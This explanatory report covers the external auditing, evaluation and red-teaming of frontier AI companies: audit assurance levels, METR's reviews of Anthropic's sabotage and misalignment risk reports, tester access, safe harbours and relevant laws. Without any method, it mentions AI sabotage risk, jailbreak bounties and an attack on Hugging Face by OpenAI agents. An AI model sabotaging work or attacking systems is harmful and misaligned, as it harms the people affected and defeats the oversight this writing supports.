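| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; unredacted safety cases; samples of logs; records of decisions; staff from several departments | That nobody has falsified the records or hidden the worst ones | Expected by early to mid-2026 |
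| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full workings of all models; detailed logs and computing accounts; any area of concern | That the company hasn't managed an unusually elaborate deception | No |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All relevant systems, hardware and governance, with checks designed to detect active deception | Nothing that would materially change the conclusion | No |

At AAL-1, an auditor checking the phishing company's promise to close abusive accounts within a day might read the policy and ask a manager whether staff follow it. At AAL-2, the auditor could check a sample of account logs, and at AAL-3 could pull any log at any time. At AAL-4, the auditor would also need a way to establish that the logs were genuine.

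Audits at the two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for the most capable AI systems generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 still need technical research, for instance on how to prove that a record is authentic.

Companies have described a more modest role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out practices among the forum's members, which are AI developers, and explicitly leaves broader auditing aside. In this account, outside assessment can do three things for a company's own safety work:

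- It can confirm the work, by repeating tests, reviewing their design or checking whether the safety argument holds together.
- It can make the conclusions more robust, by testing the same claims with methods that the outsiders choose.
- It can supplement the company's staff with expertise or extra people that the company lacks.

Repeating a test is most useful when the result is surprising or close to a limit. Suppose a company will add expensive filters once 5% of novices succeed at phishing with its model's help, and its own test gives 4.8%. An outsider should probably run that test again, and may find that a small change in the prompt changes the score, or that the company made a scoring error. Reviewing the test's design can show that it measures the wrong thing, but won't catch mistakes made while running it.

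The forum's approach is cheaper than a full audit, and companies can use it now. Its weakness is that the company generally decides which claims outsiders examine, when, and how deeply. An outsider who confirms the 4.8% figure has no particular reason to find out that a large customer uses a version with weaker filters. Using outsiders to supplement a company's staff isn't really a check on the company, though it may well produce better tests.

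### What published reports let outsiders check

Most people will never see a company's internal records, so they depend on the reports that developers publish about new models. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examines reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its main criticism is that the companies reported results that often looked strong, then concluded that the model wasn't too dangerous without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. This problem was worst for biological and cyber risks. The reports also gave too little detail for outsiders to judge how well the testers had drawn out the models' abilities.

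Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) made a more systematic comparison and were less critical. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, they checked three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. For most benchmarks, two analysts independently judged whether each report met each criterion. The researchers then showed their judgements to the companies.

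Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison and fully met 8 of them, but no single report came close to those totals. For any one benchmark, the Gemini report at least partly met no more than 5 of the 19 applicable criteria, and the Claude report no more than 11 of 23. None of the three gave an example question, a full account of how testers elicited the model's abilities, or a concrete result that would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

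Omissions like these can change how a result looks. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology troubleshooting test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, so this wasn't concealment. But a reader who saw only the two scores of 59% would have missed an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill.

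The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. A regulator who saw the comparison with experts would probably ask quite different questions from one who saw only the comparison with earlier models.

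The study looked only at benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well companies report red-teaming or trials with people. It also chose companies whose reports were among the most detailed. Some competitors had published nothing, or too little to compare.

STREAM mostly covers the test itself. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators also report the circumstances of their work: who they are, what they covered, their methods, the access and resources they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the results. Most of the existing reports the paper examined left out important details, such as the evaluators' conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. For the phishing company, a card would at least show that the four-week red team was two former employees who could only use the public website.

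Even with a better form, a company can answer every question truthfully about a poor test, and an outside reader can't tell whether the answers are true. Some details of biological tests are also too dangerous to publish, so STREAM gives credit if a third party confirms that it has seen the missing details.

Some companies have since started publishing an overall argument about risk and letting outsiders review it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's case that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts, and Brundage and colleagues count its review among the first AAL-1 audits.

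A later review found more to criticise. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) concluded in May that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

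METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and other evidence that emerged after the model's release supported that conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. This matters because a company that reaches the right answer by a weak argument may reach the wrong one next time. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review.

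### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then examined the company itself, trying to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research and, if so, by how much. This affects many other safety judgements, because a company whose models improve faster has less time to notice a dangerous ability and prepare for it.

The work lasted from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR's information included training metrics, the computing power used for training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model, according to a list from its report quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR also had staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*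 (Brinsa, 2026) points out that one of the most useful facts was the date when most employees could start using each model.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. In its main analysis, METR found that the index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. For example, an index that used to rise by 10 points a year would now rise by 19.

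The confidence interval for the 1.9 estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

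METR also tried to establish what caused the speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain it, and estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. That estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the figure.

In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how this could be consistent with the overall figure of two. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one unit, doubling the total from two to four requires three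 units from better methods, so the methods must improve three times as fast.

Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the work, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much work. Cotra uses a range of two to three for the increase in this rate, which takes four to nine times the work, and raises this to perhaps ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. These assumptions are simple and uncertain, but they show why an auditor can't measure the company's progress by what staff say about their own speed.

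Prompting alone could not have settled any of this. Outsiders can measure how good each public model is, but Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration is clearer when the unreleased models are included. Even someone with unlimited use of every internal model would have learned only how capable each one was, not how much computing power went into it, how many people worked on it or when its developers began using it to build the next one.

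Access to private documents also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under twofold, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but wrote that an overall speed-up of more than twofold seemed "plausible". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

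The difference matters because a doubling of progress due to AI is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Cotra thinks METR's findings suggest that Anthropic had already met it.

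Readers can check only part of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. The missing parts include METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

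The public still relies heavily on METR's judgement, which is better than relying only on Anthropic's because METR chose its own methods and reached a conclusion the company hadn't published. On the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, the assessment had some features of AAL-2, such as the interviews and the unredacted risk report. But it covered one question, lasted 11 weeks and depended on records that Anthropic could have declined to supply.

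### Where audits fall short

An audit can be out of date when it appears. METR's review of the August risk report covered models from mid-July but was published on November 5, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each audit to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Automated monitoring would track the parts that change quickly, and auditors would return for major releases and serious incidents. For the phishing company, if the fraud filter changed, the part of the audit that depended on the filter would lapse.

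Auditors also need a standard to audit against. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there are no technical standards for evaluating the most capable models, so assessors design their tests differently and the results are hard to compare. An auditor can still check whether a company kept its own promises, but this favours companies that promise little. Stelling and colleagues gave the safety frameworks of 12 companies a median score of 18%, so a company could follow its framework perfectly and still manage its risks badly.

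But a detailed standard can lead to box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors who focus on procedure can miss problems that affect a whole company. The auditors of Enron and Wirecard failed to stop enormous frauds, though partly because they depended on a few large clients. The public also tends to believe that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, which auditors don't promise. An AI auditor with a checklist might confirm that the phishing company had red-teamed its assistant but not check how well it had done so.

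To protect against this, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and change the scope of the audit when something looks wrong. They also include red-teaming among the auditor's methods, with limited use at AAL-1 and more at AAL-2. Even if the phishing company has complete logs, keeps its promises and employs honest staff, it may have missed that its assistant will write fake tax demands, because nobody has tried asking for one.

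## Outside testers: access, independence and legal duties

Suppose a tax adviser who uses a company's AI assistant asks it, out of curiosity, for a fake tax demand and gets one. The adviser has found a flaw that the company's red team and auditor both missed, but may have broken the terms of use, could lose the account, and doesn't know whom to tell. A contractor who found the same flaw would be paid and have a contact at the company, but might not be free to publish anything.

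### Five positions an outside tester can hold

| Position | Who grants access | Who pays | Who decides on publication | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | The company | The company | Usually the company, through the contract | The contract authorises the testing |
| Government institute | Usually the company, by voluntary agreement | Taxpayers | The institute, within the terms of the agreement | The agreement, and in some places a statute |
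| Unpaid evaluator | The company | Donors, though the company may supply free use of its models | Depends on the agreement; the company may hold a veto | The agreement |
| Bug-bounty participant | The company, through the programme's rules | The company, for each accepted finding | Often the company | A promise not to sue, within the programme's scope |
| Uninvited researcher | Nobody: the researcher uses the public product or downloads the weights | An employer, a grant or the researcher | The researcher | Very little |

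In four of the five rows, the tester usually depends on the company's goodwill. Apollo Research (2026) notes that several companies have voluntarily given outside evaluators access to models before release. The European Commission is an exception among government bodies because Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows it to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and to appoint independent experts to do the work.

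METR is the best-known unpaid evaluator. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports and wrote 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Evaluators can study a closed model before its release only if the developer gives them access.

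Unpaid reviewers aren't necessarily free to publish what they find either. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose these terms at the start of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and add that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. This disclosure is useful to readers, but they would not have seen it if Anthropic had vetoed publication.

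Bounties can also restrict what testers disclose. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for biological jailbreaks offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. That is sensible for instructions about pathogens, but it means the public learns the result only if OpenAI announces it.

Most of the testing that developers publish is their own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them, and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' reports, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. The paper includes only what the organisations disclose, so it may miss other funding.

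### Safe harbours and shared reports

AI companies' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which is what an uninvited red-teamer does. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for this research (a technical safe harbour). The technical safe harbour may matter more from day to day, because a company can ban an account automatically but needs lawyers and a reason to sue.

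A fraudster could claim to be a researcher. A legal safe harbour can address this by protecting certain conduct, whatever the person's job. It would protect the tax adviser who reports the fake demand but not someone who sends it to a pensioner. An automatic filter can't tell the two apart, because it checks only the request and both people typed the same one. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest letting an independent body vet researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers a proper appeal.

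Existing law protects outside testers only a little. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing or banning testers, and it's unclear whether getting a chatbot to produce an insult counts as security research. Some tests are illegal whatever the company promises. Making sexual images of children is a crime even if the purpose is to check whether a model can do it, so in November 2025 the UK government proposed a law that would let authorised testers run such checks.

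A researcher who is safe from a lawsuit still needs somewhere to send the finding. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, proposes a standard report form, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a coordination centre that passes each report to every developer it may affect. If the tax adviser's request also works on four competing assistants, the adviser could send one report to the centre. Currently, the adviser has to find five addresses and fill in five different forms, and will probably give up after the first.

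Computer security has used such centres for decades, but AI flaws are harder to handle this way. A software company can usually patch a bug and tell customers to update, whereas a jailbreak may keep working in slightly altered forms for months. A central store of jailbreaks that work on several models would also be a valuable target for theft, so the centre would need tight control over who sees what, especially for biological misuse.

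Companies have also begun to report their own failures. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a framework in September 2026 for reporting misalignment incidents, which would bring in third-party auditors for more complex cases. The framework is voluntary, like the White House's AI framework. It covers only incidents the company notices, so it wouldn't help the tax adviser.

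### Amodei's proposal

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that every leading AI company give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. This is the first of three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Evaluators need this access because a promise to slow down is of little use if nobody can check it. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step at once and named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator.

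Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, but the essay concedes that they aren't enough because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

According to Krywko, the evaluators would get access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

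On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive this kind of access. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. The rest of METR is walled off from the team's work.

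Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information from outside evaluators, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It reasons that a leak about architecture would be damaging because evaluators also work with its competitors, and that architecture seldom matters to a risk assessment. If architecture does matter, someone at Anthropic can approve an exception.

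Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels:

- At the first, an evaluator sees only what a narrow study needs, and publishes with Anthropic's approval.
- At the second, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require the removal of certain kinds of information, but the evaluator may say publicly whether the removal was justified.
- At the third, the evaluator has employee-like access, with the same publication rights as at the second.

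Only METR is at the third level so far. Anthropic can't silence METR altogether, and METR can tell readers what access it had, but Anthropic has the final say on whether a piece of information belongs to one of the kinds that can be redacted.

### Objections, and the case for some secrecy

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that Amodei's view of the task was "extremely naive". His first objection is about access. Auditors mainly need to talk to people, so he considers a million documents as useless as none. An audit team also needs a counterpart for each role on the development team, or nobody can examine that role's work. Six people would struggle to do that at a company of Anthropic's size.

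The second objection is that auditors who get a desk and come to Friday drinks will make friends there and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Addressing one of these objections can make the other worse. The October terms partly address the first by putting evaluators in the building and encouraging staff to talk to them, but this contact can also lead to friendships that make evaluators less independent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces the same problem with the inspectors it stations at power plants, and it limits how many years each can stay at one site. AI companies could also rotate evaluators, or use several organisations that check each other's conclusions. Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators at the third level.

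Redaction is harder to fix. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right in its first proposal to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions, regardless of the rules. In October, Evelyn Aswad asked more broadly whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight at all (*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, 2026).

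Another critic, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, disputes the comparison with banks that Amodei uses as a precedent. Bank supervisors have legal authority, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges also argues that METR lacks the staff and independence for the job. The lack of secure authority is the most serious of the three problems, because hiring more staff would not fix it.

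The argument for redaction is that evaluators would see less without it. If METR could publish anything it saw, a company would have a strong reason to show it very little. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything because some safety information would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it shows the material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions with as much of the evidence as they can.

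Companies also have a security reason to be cautious, because each outside login gives thieves another way in. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts to match types of access with their risks and ways to reduce those risks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both developers and evaluators need privacy. A developer that saw an evaluator's private test questions could train its next model on them.

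This is a good argument for keeping some evidence secret, but not for letting the company decide which evidence. A neutral arbiter with the same clearance could rule on disputed redactions. The question of who decides has already come up in practice, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment.

Secrecy also creates a problem that an arbiter wouldn't solve. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies don't make structured claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. An evaluator's verdict therefore rests on judgement. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't argue with that judgement, and the field can't develop standards from it.

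### Who counts as independent

The organisations most able to do this work come from a small community that some people don't trust. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. It has disclosed, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

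Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the complaint to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations. Bak-Coleman says many of them grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has heavily funded work on AI risk. The same names recur on their boards. For example, one METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of another member organisation used to advise OpenAI.

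None of this shows that any particular result is wrong, and METR has published conclusions that Anthropic hadn't. People who have worked at AI companies are surely well suited to evaluating models, as companies and safety officials say. Their shared backgrounds are more likely to affect which questions they ask. If most evaluators worry about AI takeover, they may do excellent work on that and leave fraud or discrimination to others.

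The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that AI companies not own or govern their evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings. It also asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose the terms of their access.

Large contractors don't necessarily do better by that standard. On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work. It says the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or a government, but neither source exists yet. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models under a December 2025 partnership. This seems to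 conflict with the forum's rule about other business.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic's policy framework from June would require developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would use a rating and assignment system to stop them from choosing a lenient one.

The White House has an interest in who tests AI models, because it would rather have the industry police itself than regulate it. According to Curi, some officials there consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. As competitors, the labs would be motivated to find faults, but it's hard to imagine them showing each other anything important.

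### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

An independent evaluator with excellent access achieves little if the company ignores the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of what happened after outside evaluators reported their findings. It collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and could point to a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

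The researchers found no specific and proportionate company response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and linked to the finding. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

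The 86% could include problems that companies fixed, because a company that repaired a flaw quietly, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Some repairs may also be too sensitive to describe. The researchers limit their conclusion to public evidence. A company that wants credit for listening to outsiders could add a line to its next system card saying which finding led to which change, which would take far less work than embedding six people.

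The study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up. Such a procedure might give the phishing company 30 days to answer the tax adviser's report and require somebody to retest the assistant afterwards.

### What the law requires

Few laws make companies do any of this. The table shows the position in December 2026.

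| Text | Status | Red-teaming | Other evaluation | Outside audit | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding; enforceable since August 2026 | Required, as "adversarial testing" | Required | Not required | Mainly to regulators |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | A listed method of evaluation | Required of signatories, usually with outside evaluators | Not required | Mainly to regulators, with some published summaries |
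| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required | Risk assessment, by methods the developer chooses | Not required | Required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; due to take effect in January 2027 | Not required | Similar to California | Not required | Required |
| US federal guidance and accord | Voluntary for developers | Recommended | Recommended | Pledged by signatories of the accord | No general duty |
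| Ofcom's paper on red-teaming | Not binding | Encouraged | Discussed as a complement | Not required | Not required |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act is the only one of these provisions that requires red-teaming almost by name. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The duties began in August 2025, but the system for enforcing them started only a year later, as Just Security pointed out. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

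The Act doesn't require companies to use outside testers. But in July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice as one way to show compliance, and companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find a suitable evaluator after a proper search. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

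The code also contains something close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing their models or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as leaving users' confidential data alone. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. But these promises cover only evaluators the company has accepted into its programme, so the tax adviser would still risk retaliation.

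California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators. But if a company promises red-teaming in its framework, it must carry it out, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

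New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows California's law after amendments. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Neither state requires an audit, but Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect companies more than people.

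The 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government their red-team results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and no general federal duty has replaced it. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI recommends red-teaming, but it is voluntary. An April 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, but the memo does not bind developers.

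The government moved back towards testing in 2026, when leading companies agreed to submit models for national-security evaluation before release. Tech Policy Press had objected to an earlier version of the plan, arguing that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, particularly if the companies under review help design it.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page pact calls for four layers of checks at the companies, including outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it can't be enforced in court. He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*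 (2026). Amodei called the accord only "a start", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed putting auditing and embedded evaluators into law.

Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, published a discussion paper, *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms*, in July 2024. Ofcom considers red-teaming a useful way to find weaknesses, but thinks companies should combine it with other safeguards. The paper suggests practices companies could adopt and creates no new duty. The Act requires the services it covers to assess the risk of illegal content, including fraud, but doesn't require them to red-team.

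Most of these rules probably wouldn't apply to the phishing company. Its assistant is unlikely to count as a model with systemic risk, and California's law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Fake bank emails that cost customers $120,000 a year fall far below that threshold. Ordinary consumer and fraud law may still apply after somebody loses money, but none of the AI-specific texts clearly requires the company to test, before the tax adviser asks, whether its assistant will write a fake tax demand.
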